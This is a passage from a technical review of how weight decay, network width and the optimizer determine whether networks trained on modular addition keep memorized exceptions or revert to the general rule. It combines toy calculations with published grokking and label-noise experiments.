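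Suppose that the model has first fit everything from memory, with w = 0. To keep an exact fit, each ordinary memory must equal 1 − w and the exception's memory must equal 11 − w. The sum of squares is then

w² + 98(1 − w)² + (11 − w)²

which is smallest when 100w = 109, so w = 1.09. Under very weak decay, the model approaches this solution as follows.

| Time since the fit | Shared weight w | Each ordinary memory | Exception's memory | Sum of squares |
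|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 219 |
| 1/λ | 0.69 | 0.31 | 10.31 | 116.3 |
| 3/λ | 1.04 | −0.04 | 9.96 | 100.5 |
| Limit | 1.09 | −0.09 | 9.91 | 100.2 |

The model generalizes late but still fits the exception, outputting 11 for it in every row. It has no memory for an unseen example, so it outputs w, which rises from 0 to nearly the correct value of 1. The exception's memory shrinks by only a tenth, because the shared weight now supplies part of the answer. At the end, this memory contributes 98.2 of the total of 100.2. Decay acts on it more strongly than on any other weight but can't remove it, because the model would then no longer fit the exception.

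The exception also affects what remains of the ordinary memories. If all 99 targets were 1, the smallest exact fit would have w = 0.99 and memories of 0.01. The exception pulls w above 1, so each ordinary memory must be negative to offset the excess, and it is nine times as large as before. If real networks behave similarly, a few exceptions could cause some memorization to remain for pairs that follow the rule.

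Exceptions that have something in common can be stored with much less squared weight. Suppose w stays at 1 and each of the 34 relabelled pairs of a constraint such as "never answer 0" needs a prediction 10 higher than the rule gives. Storing them separately takes 34 × 100 = 3,400 in squared weight. If the network also has a weight that contributes to all 34 predictions, the exact fit with the least squared weight sets that weight to 9.71 and leaves 0.29 for each separate memory, for a total of about 97. The prediction for an untrained pair of the same kind would then be 10.71, close to the exceptions' target of 11. So weak decay could turn a list of exceptions into a general restriction that also covers the 79 pairs left out of training. This requires a network with weights that can contribute to every prediction in the group, and a drift that doesn't stop early at a solution with more squared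 weight.

### Weight that the training answers don't depend on

Sager and colleagues measured how much weight a network could lose without changing its training answers. They took the directions in which a small change to the weights leaves every score on the training pairs the same, to a first approximation, and defined q as the length of the weight vector's component in those directions. The toy model has only one such direction, in which w rises and all 99 memories fall by the same amount. During the drift, the model's q falls from 10.9 to 0, while the weight norm falls only from 14.8 to 10.0.

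They compared nine learning rules on addition modulo 31, with three runs each. Some rules replaced the gradient of the loss with another signal. Feedback alignment, for instance, sends the errors back through the network using fixed random weights. By epoch 300, all 27 networks answered every training pair correctly and every test pair wrongly, but q was already at most 22.0 in the networks that would later grok and at least 27.7 in the others. The ranges of their total weight norms overlapped. By epoch 15,000, average q had fallen from 29.9 at the start to between 5.3 and 8.5 for the five rules that grokked. For the four rules that only memorized, it was between 26 and 135.

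The theory offers an explanation for this difference. If moving the weights in some direction doesn't change the training scores, it doesn't change the loss either, so the loss gradient has no component in that direction and decay can shrink the weights along it. A learning signal other than the loss gradient may keep pushing the weights in that direction and prevent decay from shrinking them.

Varying the decay setting makes q a less reliable predictor. With ordinary gradients and a decay of 0.0001, all five networks grokked although their average q at epoch 300 was 31.3, higher than in some networks that only memorized. With a decay of 0.01, q dropped to 1.7 by epoch 750, but the networks failed to fit the training set.

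Every label in these experiments was a correct sum, so they did not test exceptions. If the theory carries over to exceptions, q should fall during grokking while the network still gives the trained answers to them. Measuring both q and those answers in the same run would test the theory more directly than measuring accuracy alone.

### Where the argument weakens

The theorem requires the network to finish fitting the training data long before weight decay has much effect. Grokking experiments don't always meet this condition. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, the product of learning rate and weight decay was 0.001, so the timescale 1/λ corresponds to 1,000 steps. The memorization phase lasted about 1,400 steps, so decay was already shrinking the weights substantially during that phase.

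Weight decay of finite strength also leaves the network's fit slightly imperfect. In a simplified setting, *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* proves that the remaining error is proportionally largest in the parts of the target that the network's current features represent poorly. Those parts probably include an isolated exception. Whether the error can grow until the exception reverts depends on how much weight the exception needs, which the next section discusses.

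The theory also doesn't cover the loss function that Nanda and colleagues used, the logarithmic loss described earlier, known as cross-entropy. This loss never reaches exactly zero, so there is no zero-loss manifold for the weights to drift along. Without decay, the weights of a network that fits its data grow without limit. Boursier and colleagues exclude such growth by assuming bounded weights, and Musat lists cross-entropy among the cases that the work doesn't cover.

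Part of Musat's argument still applies. Under gradient flow, the loss plus the penalty never increases, whatever the loss function. If another answer scores at least as high as the required one, the required answer has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that example is at least ln 2, about 0.69. Once the summed training loss plus the penalty falls below ln 2, the network therefore cannot later get any training example wrong, whether or not it is an exception. If the network can fit all its examples and decay is weak enough, some weight settings meet this condition, but training is not guaranteed to find them.

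AdamW, the optimizer that Nanda and colleagues used, doesn't follow gradient flow. Because it rescales its steps and decouples weight decay, the sum of loss and penalty can increase during training. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) cites the work of Boursier and colleagues and of Musat as a proposed framework for grokking, but notes that large modern networks are usually trained with decoupled decay.

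*Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) gives a different limit for full-batch AdamW. If training converges, no weight ends up larger in size than 1 divided by the decay coefficient, and no small change within that cap lowers the original training loss to first order. Within the cap, the limit depends only on the training loss, which includes the exceptions. But the result doesn't favor solutions with a smaller sum of squared weights, so it doesn't imply that AdamW finds a way to store the exceptions with a smaller sum.

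The cap can also prevent a model from fitting an exception. With the decay of 1 that Nanda and colleagues used, no weight can exceed 1 in the limit. In the toy model, the best permitted solution then has w = 1 and an exception memory of 1, so the model answers 2 instead of 11. A real network can spread one memory over many small weights, so the cap may matter much less there.

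## Theory of stronger weight decay: what it costs to store an exception

When weight decay is strong enough to compete with the training loss, a network may stop fitting some training examples, because training settles where the sum of the loss and the decay penalty is small. An exception can revert while it is still in the training data if storing it increases the penalty more than it reduces the loss. The added penalty depends on how the network stores the exception and on how many other training examples use the same storage.

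### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes grokking as a competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms that turn inputs into scores. One circuit memorizes the training pairs and the other computes the general rule. A circuit's efficiency is how strongly it favours the right answers for a given weight norm, the total size of its weights. When two circuits are scaled so that their average scores match, the more efficient one has the smaller norm.

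Even after the network gets every training pair right, larger weights still lower the loss slightly, while weight decay shrinks them. A more efficient circuit lowers the loss more per unit of weight, so it ends up stronger. If the general circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn, the network memorizes first and later shifts weight from the memorizing circuit to the general one.

Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorizing, each multiplied by an adjustable strength. When the general table needed half the weight norm of the memorizing one and started out slower, the loss on unseen examples fell late, as in grokking. When the general table needed twice the norm, its strength never grew. When both tables learned at the same speed, the loss fell without a delay.

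How far the shift goes depends on how quickly a circuit's scores grow with its weights. Suppose scaling all its weights by c multiplies its scores by c^κ. The best solution uses only the most efficient circuit if κ is 2 or more, but keeps every circuit at some strength if κ is below 2. In the simulation, κ was 1.2, and by the paper's formula the memorizing table keeps an eighth of the general table's strength. The 101-weight model from the forum discussion corresponds to κ = 1, so some memorization survives in it no matter how long it trains.

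The general circuit isn't always the more efficient one. Memorization takes more weight as the training set grows, because the network has to change what it has stored for nearly every new pair, whereas the rule already covers new pairs. To measure this on addition modulo 113, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on completely random labels, so that they could only memorize. They trained others on large sets of correct sums and checked that the waves of the Fourier circuit accounted for over 95% of the size of the scores. For a given score on the right answer, the memorizing networks needed more weight when they had more training pairs, and the general networks did not. The results varied a lot with the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed less weight than the general ones.

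Almost every label in the random-label networks was an exception, so the same measurement shows that storing exceptions takes a larger weight norm as their number rises. But these networks had not learned a rule that the exceptions had to override.

At some critical training set size, the two circuits should be equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six of the 200 networks ended with middling test accuracy, as expected if neither circuit had become dominant.

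Stronger decay shrinks both circuits and can speed up the transition, but it doesn't change which one gives more score per unit of weight. Consistent with this, when the same team took networks that had learned the whole table and trained them further on a small part of it, final test accuracy was nearly the same at every decay strength they tried.

This is hard to reconcile with the guess by Nanda and colleagues that only strong weight decay favours the circuit over the small lookup table for addition modulo 53. If the efficiency account is right, the networks with weaker decay may have just needed longer training.

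### What changes when some labels break the rule

The proof that weight decay favours the efficient circuit assumes that both circuits give identical scores on every training pair. The network can then swap one for the other without changing the loss, so only the amount of weight matters. An exception breaks this assumption because the Fourier circuit and the memory give different answers for that pair. Moving weight from the memory to the circuit raises the loss on the exception, and whether the move still lowers the sum of the loss and the weight penalty depends on how heavily training penalizes weight. The strength of decay doesn't change how the circuits rank on clean data, but it should help determine whether an exception stays memorized.

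The network can use the rule everywhere and add a small memory for the exceptions, rather than storing a complete lookup table. Varma and colleagues argue that a new training example requires no extra weight if the network already predicts its label, but that otherwise the network needs more weight to bring the loss down. The rule always predicts the wrong label for an exception, so each isolated exception adds to the weight.

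### A threshold for one exception

A simplified calculation, which none of the cited papers contains, roughly estimates how much weight decay an exception can withstand. It assumes a network that has learned the rule and has N training examples, one of which is an exception. On that example, the component that computes the rule scores the rule's label higher than the required answer by r. Another component adds z to the required answer's score on this example and changes nothing else. The network gives the required answer if z is larger than r.

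Suppose the component consists of two weights, u and v, whose product is z. For a given z, the decay penalty (λ/2)(u² + v²) is smallest when u and v are equal in size, and it then equals λz. Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, prove that the factors of such a product are equal in size at every local minimum, whatever the loss. They use this to drive unneeded weights to zero.

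If only the rule label and the required answer matter, the part of the total that depends on z is

(1/N) · log(1 + e^(r − z)) + λz

The factor 1/N comes from averaging the training loss over all examples. For each unit of score, a slight increase in z adds λ to the penalty and lowers the loss by P/N, where P is the probability that the network gives to the rule label. The two effects balance when P = λN, so the required answer gets a probability of 1 − λN. The network therefore answers with the exception only if λN is below 1/2.

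For the roughly 3,830 training pairs of the standard experiment, the limit on λ is about 0.00013, regardless of the lead r. A more confident rule requires the network to store a larger z, but each unit of z adds the same weight penalty and removes the same amount of loss near the tie. The table gives the outcome for a lead of 15, which is roughly what the final loss of Nanda and colleagues' network suggests.

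| λN | Decay λ for N = 3,830 | Stored score z | Probability of the required answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000026 | 17.2 | 90% | the exception |
| 0.5 | 0.00013 | 15 | 50% | tie |
| 0.9 | 0.00023 | 12.8 | 10% | the rule label |
| 1 | 0.00026 | 0 | almost 0% | the rule label |

At λN = 0.9 the exception has reverted, but the component still supplies 12.8 of the 15 points the exception would need. In this model, the memory disappears only at about twice the decay that causes reversion.

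If the exception occurs k times in the training set, it contributes k times as much to the average loss, so the limit on λ is also k times as high. The same is true of k different exceptions that share one component. For the 34 pairs of the "never answer 0" constraint, the limit would be about 0.0044. In general, λ has to stay below half the share of the training examples that use the component. Adding more ordinary sums therefore makes a fixed set of exceptions easier to erase. If the training loss is a sum instead of an average, the limit for a single exception is 1/2, however many examples there are.

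The real limit could be higher or lower. The component also has to distinguish its pair from the rest of the 12,769, which takes more weight, and it might change the answers for other pairs. Varma and colleagues note that networks can memorize in at least two ways, one of which always gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer. Memorizing "2 and 4 make 3" that way would also change the answer for 4 and 2, which would conflict with the training set if it contained that pair with its rule label. But the component might reuse weights that the circuit already needs, without adding any for that part. The network could also reduce the rule's lead on the memorized pair instead of overcoming it.

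### Why AdamW settings don't fit the formula

Varma et al. and Nanda et al. trained with AdamW at a weight decay of 1. That is more than 7,000 times the limit for one exception among 3,830 examples, so the formula seems to predict that every exception reverts.

But at that setting the formula would rule out the general algorithm too. If all 113 answers start with equal scores, a component that raises the right answer's score on every training pair can lower the average loss by at most 112/113 per unit of score. With λ = 1, the penalty rises by 1 per unit, so adding the component would always increase the sum of loss and penalty. The network would therefore learn nothing, but in fact these networks learn addition almost perfectly.

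The formula compares the gradient of the loss with the gradient of a penalty, in the same units. AdamW rescales only the loss gradient. Multiplying the whole loss by 1/100 would therefore hardly change AdamW's steps, but under plain gradient descent it would make the decay a hundred times stronger relative to the loss. For weights used for only one exception, AdamW's rescaling also cancels most of the factor 1/N. As long as their gradient keeps the same sign, these weights move by about the learning rate at each step, as they would if they were used for a thousand examples.

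This is a further reason to expect AdamW to protect rare exceptions better than a penalty in the loss does. The size of the advantage is hard to calculate, because weights that also serve other examples receive gradients from those examples too. The formula does apply to plain gradient descent with a penalty. It also applies to Adam with the penalty in the loss if training converges, because the gradient of the loss plus the penalty is then zero.

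### When the outcome depends on training history

A network could also store the score in a single weight, or in a product of three or more. Kolb and colleagues show that for a product of D weights, the smallest possible penalty is proportional to z^(2/D). The number of weights therefore affects both the limit and how the memory behaves near it. The next table again assumes 3,830 examples and a lead of 15.

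| Weights multiplied together | Smallest penalty for a score z | Highest decay at which the network gives the exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | λz²/2 | 0.0000087 |
| 2 | λz | 0.00013 |
| 3 | 1.5 · λ · z^(2/3) | 0.00032, if the memory already exists |

When a memory uses one weight, each additional unit of score adds more to the weight decay penalty than the one before. With two weights, every unit adds the same amount. With three, each unit adds less than the one before, and the penalty per unit grows without limit as the score approaches zero. Because each unit of score reduces the loss by at most 1/N, a three-weight memory that starts close enough to zero always shrinks back to zero, however weak the decay.

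At λ = 0.00026, twice the limit for a two-weight memory, three equal weights that start above 1 grow until the stored score reaches about 15.4, and the network answers with the exception. With the same training data and decay, three equal weights that start below 1 shrink to zero, and the network gives the rule label.

A temporary increase in decay can also erase a memory permanently. When decay is above about 0.00057, the three-weight memory shrinks to zero from any starting size. It doesn't return when the trainer sets the decay back to 0.00026, even though the exception was in the training data throughout. A two-weight memory does recover once the decay drops back below its limit, provided that a small remnant is left.

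Deep linear networks show the same distinction. They multiply several layers of weights with nothing nonlinear in between, so researchers can analyze them exactly. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that with one hidden layer (two layers of weights), the all-zero solution is either the best one or an unstable point. With two or more hidden layers, it is always a local minimum, and the network jumps between learning nothing and learning something. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (2022) traces the bad minimum at zero to weight decay, since these networks have no bad minima without it.

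*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) extends the analysis to networks with many outputs. As the penalty increases, the network loses its learned features one after another, in an order that depends on the correlations between inputs and outputs. A single exception among thousands of examples adds very little to those correlations, so by analogy it should be among the first things the network loses. But the networks in this paper are linear and minimize squared error, and according to *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025), earlier results of this type carry over to nonlinear networks only near the transition.

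There is some evidence that history matters in modular addition too. One network that Varma and colleagues trained from random weights reached a test accuracy of about 70% with around 2,000 training pairs. Networks that had already learned the whole table ended at about 70% after further training on only 800 to 1,000 pairs. This shows that the starting point can affect where training ends, but all the labels were correct sums, so it concerns the survival of the rule rather than of exceptions.

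The timing of the exceptions could therefore matter for a constraint. If they are in the data from the start, the network memorizes them along with everything else, while its weights are still large. If the trainer adds them after cleanup, the network has to memorize them starting from weights that decay has already shrunk, and it might fail at the same decay strength. The three-weight model predicts this, but it is uncertain how many weights a real network would devote to an exception. In the transformers in these experiments, a signal passes through an embedding, an attention layer, two layers of neuron weights and an output table. A memorized exception could share most of this path with the Fourier circuit, and then only the weights it adds would count toward that number.

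### Random exceptions and patterned ones

The toy calculation for weak decay suggested that exceptions with something in common are easier to store than unrelated ones. We can also compare them by counting how many of the 12,769 waves in an answer's table of scores they use. Changing the score of a single pair uses all of them in equal amounts. Changing the scores of all pairs with the same sum uses only 113, because the change depends on a + b alone. Changing the scores of all pairs with the same first number also uses 113.

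| Pairs whose score changes | Waves needed | Share of the change that lies in the circuit's 20 waves |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 12,769 | 0.16% |
| All pairs with the same sum | 113 | 8.8% |
| All pairs with the same first number | 113 | 0% |

The number of waves is only a rough guide to how much weight the network needs to store an exception. The rule "whenever a is 7, answer 0" has nothing in common with the circuit's waves, but 7 has its own row in the embedding, so the network may need only a few weights to mark that case.

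For a condition on the sum, the network can reuse the circuit itself. In the earlier example with p = 5, each answer has four output weights, the cosine and sine of its position at the two frequencies. Suppose the network must answer 1 when the sum is 0. We can do this by adding the four weights of answer 0 to those of answer 1, then setting the weights of answer 0 to zero. For a sum of 0, answer 1 then scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, answer 0 scores 0, and the others score −0.5. For a sum of 1, answer 1 also scores 1.5 and still wins. For any other sum, the right answer still scores 2, and answer 1 scores −1.

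The edited network satisfies the constraint on all five pairs that sum to 0 and adds correctly everywhere else. The edit reduces the two answers' total squared output weight from 4 to 3, but it also reduces the lead over the next-highest answer from 2.5 to 1.5 for the sums 0 and 1. The edit also works for p = 113 with the five key frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' network, but the lead for those two sums falls from about 2.4 to 0.4, so some weights would have to grow to keep the network's outputs confident.

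This way of storing the constraint needs no new neurons, and the constraint is no harder to store for 34 training pairs than for 10. In that respect it resembles the general rule, whose efficiency doesn't depend on the size of the training set. Such a constraint should therefore become part of the general solution, withstand much stronger decay than isolated exceptions, and extend to the 79 pairs left out of training. If each of the 34 pairs instead had its own arbitrary answer, the lower limit for single exceptions would apply.

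These are predictions, not measurements. Separate memories for the 34 pairs would fit the training set as well as the single rule. Weight decay favours the rule because the rule takes less weight, but the network may form the memories first.

### The Rules-and-Facts model

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, calculate how well a model can learn a rule while also memorizing labels that don't follow it. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and each label is +1 or −1. For most training examples, the rule sets the label to the sign of a fixed weighted sum of the inputs. For a share ε of the examples, called facts, the label is random, so about half of them contradict the rule. The training data doesn't mark which examples are facts. They measure how often the trained model breaks the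 rule on new inputs and how often it gets the facts wrong.

The simplest model studied is linear, with one weight per input number. It gets more of the facts wrong as the penalty on squared weights increases, while its error on the rule is lowest at an intermediate penalty. No penalty strength makes both errors reasonably low, because a linear model that had learned the rule exactly could not also fit labels that contradict the rule.

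Kernel regression does better. It predicts a label from the similarity between the new input and the training inputs, and it matches the behaviour of an extremely wide network in which only the last layer learns. In the limit of many inputs and examples, only two properties of the similarity measure matter. These are the size μ₁ of its linear part, which the model uses to learn the rule, and the size μ⋆ of its nonlinear part, which gives the model capacity to store individual facts. Whenever μ⋆ is above zero, the model memorizes every fact if the penalty is weak enough.

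For squared error, Farné and colleagues derive the penalty that gives the lowest error on the rule:

λ = μ₁² · (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆²

If the formula gives a negative value, the best penalty is practically zero. The formula sets a target for the sum of λ and μ⋆², so a model with more room for facts needs less penalty to learn the rule well. With 10% facts, the expression in the large brackets is 0.94. A similarity measure based on ReLU neurons has μ₁ = 0.5 and μ⋆ = 0.30, which gives a best penalty of about 0.14. At that penalty, the model gets some facts wrong.

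When μ⋆ is about 0.97 times μ₁, again with 10% facts, the model remembers every fact and learns the rule as well as this method allows. If μ⋆ is smaller, the model can still learn the rule equally well, but only with a penalty that keeps it from remembering some of the facts. If μ⋆ is larger, it remembers all the facts but learns the rule less well. A higher share of facts requires a larger μ⋆. So a penalty that improves performance on the rule can destroy exceptions, but the penalty isn't needed in a model with enough spare capacity.

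Even in the favourable case, the facts slow down learning of the rule. For kernel regression with squared error, quadrupling the number of training examples halves the error on new inputs. The best possible method for finding the rule, which wouldn't have to remember the facts, would cut the error to about a quarter.

These models have only one layer of trained weights and a single best solution for each penalty, so the outcome can't depend on training history. The theory also doesn't track memorized exceptions over time, which is necessary to observe cleanup.

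To see what happens when a network learns its own features, Farné and colleagues trained image classifiers on 6,144 pictures. Cats had the label +1 and dogs −1, while 1,228 automobiles had random labels and served as the facts to memorize. The researchers trained each network without weight decay, froze every layer except the last, and refitted the last layer under a range of penalties. At the penalty that worked best for new cats and dogs, a last layer using random, untrained features got many of the automobiles wrong. It got fewer wrong with the features of a trained two-layer network, and none wrong with those of a trained four-layer network.

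Decay acted only on the last layer, so this result provides little evidence about whether it would damage the memory in earlier layers. The team also trained whole networks under nine penalty strengths. The deeper networks again tended to keep all the facts while their accuracy on cats and dogs improved, but several runs near the best settings reached their time limit before settling. The team therefore treats these runs only as a qualitative check.

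The automobiles were also an easy kind of exception, because they look different from cats and dogs and the rule that separates cats from dogs has no correct label for a car. In modular addition, the rule gives every pair a label, and an exception looks like any other pair.

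## Experiments with wrong labels: when exceptions survive and when they revert

Several teams have trained networks on modular addition with wrong answers attached to some of the training pairs. Most were studying how networks cope with faulty data, but their runs also show that a network can either keep giving the wrong answers it was taught or revert to the correct ones. Exceptions tend to revert when weight decay is strong relative to the size of the network, and to survive when decay is weaker or the network is wider.

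### Raising the decay in a small network

Doshi, Das and colleagues came closest to a direct test (*To Grok or Not to Grok*, 2023). They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons to add two numbers modulo 97. Each neuron adds a weight for the first number to a weight for the second and squares the sum. With this quadratic activation, an exact formula gives weights that add correctly, which makes the trained networks easier to interpret. The loss was squared error, with a target of 1 for the labeled answer and 0 for the other 96. Each run took 2,000 AdamW steps on the whole training set at a learning rate of 0.01.

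In their main comparison, the training set was half of the table, about 4,700 pairs. They replaced 35% of its labels, about 1,650, with labels drawn at random from all 97 answers. One in 97 of these draws gives the rule label by chance, and the others create exceptions. The outcome depended on the decay setting:

| Weight decay | Shrinkage per step | Unseen pairs | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | almost all correct | kept |
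| 5 | 5% | almost all correct | some revert |
| 15 | 15% | all correct | practically all revert |
| 20 | 20% | all correct at first, later chance level | revert, then the rule is lost too |

(The shrinkage assumes that AdamW multiplies decay by learning rate, as it does in PyTorch.)

At weight decay 15, the network gave the correct sum for pairs it had been trained to get wrong, even though those pairs stayed in the training data with their wrong labels and raised the loss at every step. So keeping exceptions in the training data does not guarantee that the network will remember them. But this decay was extreme, since even a decay of 5 removed fifty times as much of each weight per step as in the main run of Nanda and colleagues.

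Doshi and colleagues also plotted the scores that each network gave to all 97 answers on four of the corrupted pairs. The trained answer and the rule label stood out in every phase. Without decay, the trained answer scored higher. At decay 5, the two scored about the same, and at decay 15 the trained answer scored far lower. Some trace of the exceptions therefore seems to have remained after they reverted. The two-weight model in the previous section behaves this way when decay is somewhat above its limit.

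### The phase diagram

For each decay setting, Doshi and colleagues tested 323 combinations of 17 training shares, from 10 to 90% of all examples, and 19 corruption levels, from 0 to 90%. They sorted the trained networks into phases by training and test accuracy. Training accuracy means agreement with the labels in the training set, including the wrong ones. In the table, s is the percentage of corrupted labels.

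| Phase | Test accuracy | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | at least 90% | at least 90% |
| Partial inversion | at least 90% | below 90%, but at least 105 − s |
| Full inversion | at least 90% | below 105 − s |
| Memorization | below 90% | at least 90% |
| Forgetting or confusion | below 90% | below 90% |

"Inversion" means that the network does better on unseen pairs than on its training set, which is unusual. In forgetting, the network performs well and then its performance collapses, whereas in confusion it never performs well.

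The thresholds are fairly loose. A network that answers all ordinary pairs correctly and has lost every exception should have a training accuracy of 100 − s, and the threshold adds 5 points to allow for lucky guesses and random variation. At 35% corruption, full inversion covers any training accuracy below 70%, so a network in that phase could still give the trained answer for up to a seventh of its exceptions. A network in the coexistence phase could have lost more than a quarter of them.

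The thresholds don't distinguish survival from reversion when there are few exceptions. With 5% corruption, a network that has lost every exception still agrees with 95% of its training labels, so it meets the conditions for both coexistence and full inversion. The same overlap exists at 10%. The phase diagram is therefore informative about heavily corrupted training sets, but not about the handful of exceptions that make up a constraint.

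Without weight decay, networks with enough training data and moderate corruption reached coexistence. With very little data or very heavy corruption, they memorized all the training data and did not generalize. Stronger decay let them generalize from less data and widened the range of conditions that produced full inversion, but at a weight decay of 20, forgetting became the dominant outcome.

More training data made the rule more robust to corruption, because the network saw more correct sums. Some exceptions also reverted without weight decay, but only when the training set was large. This is probably because the network could not store them all. At a fixed corruption level, a larger training set contains more exceptions, but the network still has only 500 neurons. Results for a network with 5,000 neurons support this explanation. Without decay, its phase diagram had no region of partial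 inversion, which Doshi and colleagues attribute to its greater capacity to memorize.

### The exceptions revert after the network has generalized

With regularization, the network first grokked, reaching high accuracy on both unseen and training pairs, so it had learned the rule and still gave the trained answers for its exceptions. Then the exceptions reverted, and training accuracy dropped suddenly from 100% to about (100 − s)%, or 65% in the main comparison.

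Exceptions therefore last longer than the ordinary memories that Nanda and colleagues tracked, which had mostly stopped contributing to the network's answers before test accuracy rose. Anyone who tested a constraint soon after the network generalized could find it fully intact and miss its later loss.

The sudden drop suggests that the exceptions depend on one another. If each had its own small circuit and its own limit, they might revert at different times, and training accuracy might decline gradually. But accuracy records only which answer scores highest, so it could also drop suddenly after the exceptions had weakened over a long period at fairly similar rates. Doshi and colleagues published accuracy for the training set as a whole, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

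At decay 20, the network went through the same stages and then lost the rule as well, with accuracy on all pairs falling to chance as its weights shrank toward zero. Doshi and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation. With quadratic neurons, the gradient depends on higher powers of the weights, especially once the network has generalized, so it weakens faster than the decay does as the weights shrink. The three-weight memory in the previous section similarly disappears for good once it becomes too small.

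They saw forgetting only with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, and expected plain gradient descent to settle where the gradient and weight decay balance. But the runs that forgot training examples in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* used plain SGD without momentum, with the penalty in the loss, so forgetting doesn't require an adaptive optimizer. The findings may still be compatible, because that paper also counts a run as forgetting if its weights settle at some nonzero size.

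### Other networks and other kinds of regularization

The main pattern also appears in networks without quadratic neurons. Doshi and colleagues trained one-layer transformers for 3,000 steps and three-layer ReLU networks for 5,000 steps, with three random seeds each. In both, stronger decay made the networks memorize fewer wrong labels and follow the rule more often, and decay was essential for full inversion. Two-layer ReLU networks had a similar phase diagram, but without the forgetting phase. The diagram for modular multiplication was almost the same as the one for addition.

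The loss function made more difference. With cross-entropy, the loss in most grokking experiments, networks needed much more regularization to cope with wrong labels. Exceptions reverted only within a narrow band of decay settings. Below that band they survived, and above it the network failed to learn the training data at all. An experimenter who increases the decay in large steps could easily skip the band and never see exceptions revert.

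Like weight decay, moderate dropout made exceptions revert in the two-layer network. So did BatchNorm, a layer that rescales each neuron's output using its average and spread over a batch of examples. But with dropout, transformers and three-layer networks mostly failed to learn the data, and with BatchNorm, three-layer networks always kept their exceptions.

Small batches alone were enough to make exceptions revert. Doshi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on batches of 64 pairs with 30% corruption, without weight decay or any other explicit regularization. With 40% of the table as training data, the network kept its exceptions. With 50%, some reverted, and with 80%, essentially all did. This supports the suggestion in the forum dialogue between Kaarel and Dmitry that noisy training steps can push a network out of fragile memorizing solutions. An experiment on weight decay should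 therefore use the full training set at every step, or at least include a comparison run without decay.

### Wider networks keep their exceptions

Liu and Lu varied the network's width as well as the weight decay. They trained on half the addition table modulo 113, about 6,380 pairs. Their two-layer ReLU networks had between 17 and 4,097 neurons, with each width roughly double the one before. They used cross-entropy loss and trained for 200,000 epochs of one full-batch step each. Their default was AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.1 and a single random seed.

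For a given weight decay, networks above a certain width fit their entire training set, including the wrong labels. Narrower networks often gave the rule's label for corrupted pairs. Widening a network further beyond the threshold improved accuracy on unseen pairs, or at least did not reduce it. Near the threshold, accuracy on unseen pairs was lower than on either side, a pattern researchers call double descent.

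Under stronger decay, a network had to be wider to keep its exceptions, so one that kept them under weak decay could lose them when decay increased. In one run with Adam, a decay of 0.001 and 30% wrong labels, even 2,049 neurons were too few. The relation between width and decay also appeared with other optimizers.

The exceptions in the wide networks survived because the loss gradient kept restoring the weights that store them, not because decay had too little time to act. At the default setting, decay removes 0.01% of every weight per step, so a weight that gets no gradient from the loss halves about every 6,900 steps. Over the 200,000 steps of training, it would halve about 29 times and practically vanish.

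Keeping exceptions can cost accuracy elsewhere. Liu and Lu also trained a transformer with wrong labels, and it fitted all of its training labels, right and wrong, but got only 76.8% of the unseen pairs right. The damage was much worse for Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, who used a ReLU network of 256 neurons on addition modulo 97. Swaroop trained on only 30% of the table, with AdamW at the learning rate of 0.001 and decay of 1 that Nanda and colleagues used. At every noise level, the network at some point fitted at least 99% of its training labels. Its final accuracy on unseen pairs, averaged over 15 seeds, fell steeply as the share of wrong labels rose:

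| Wrong labels in the training set | Final accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% |
| 5% | 92.7% |
| 10% | 55.2% |
| 15% | 20.7% |
| 20% | 5.2% |
| 30% | 0.4% |

With 30% wrong labels, Swaroop's network ended below the roughly 1% accuracy that guessing would give. Doshi and colleagues' network got nearly all unseen pairs right with 35% wrong labels and no weight decay. It trained on a larger share of the table and had more neurons, a different activation and a different loss, but nobody has varied these one at a time to find out which matters most. Swaroop's network had formed much of the general algorithm in its weights (discussed in the next section), but the algorithm did not control the output.

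### All the outcomes in one series

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, changed only the weight decay and saw the same network retain its exceptions, revert to the rule or collapse. They trained a two-layer network of 2,000 neurons on addition modulo 113, using 80% of the table (about 10,200 pairs) as training data and giving random labels to a tenth of those pairs (about 1,020). They used Adam and added the weight decay penalty to the loss.

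| Weight decay (penalty in the loss) | Exceptions | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | kept | essentially none correct |
| 0.0001 | almost all kept | almost all correct |
| 0.0005 | revert | almost all correct |
| 0.001 | not learned | training fails to converge |

Moderate weight decay was therefore useful even for a network meant to keep its exceptions, because the network did not learn the rule without it. Decay only five times stronger made the exceptions revert. Doubling it again prevented learning altogether, which agrees with the narrow band that Doshi and colleagues found for cross-entropy.

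The limit also provides a rough check on the simplified formula in the previous section, which applies to this form of decay. For a training set of this size, the formula predicts that an isolated exception will revert when decay exceeds about 0.00005. The measured limit is between 0.0001 and 0.0005, which is two to ten times the predicted value.

Wang and colleagues could generally reproduce their results with AdamW by making the decay setting about 1,000 times larger. They also found that Adam with the penalty in the loss suppressed the wrong labels better than AdamW did. This fits the earlier argument that AdamW protects rare exceptions better, but they compared overall accuracy and did not isolate the cause.

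### How the results fit together

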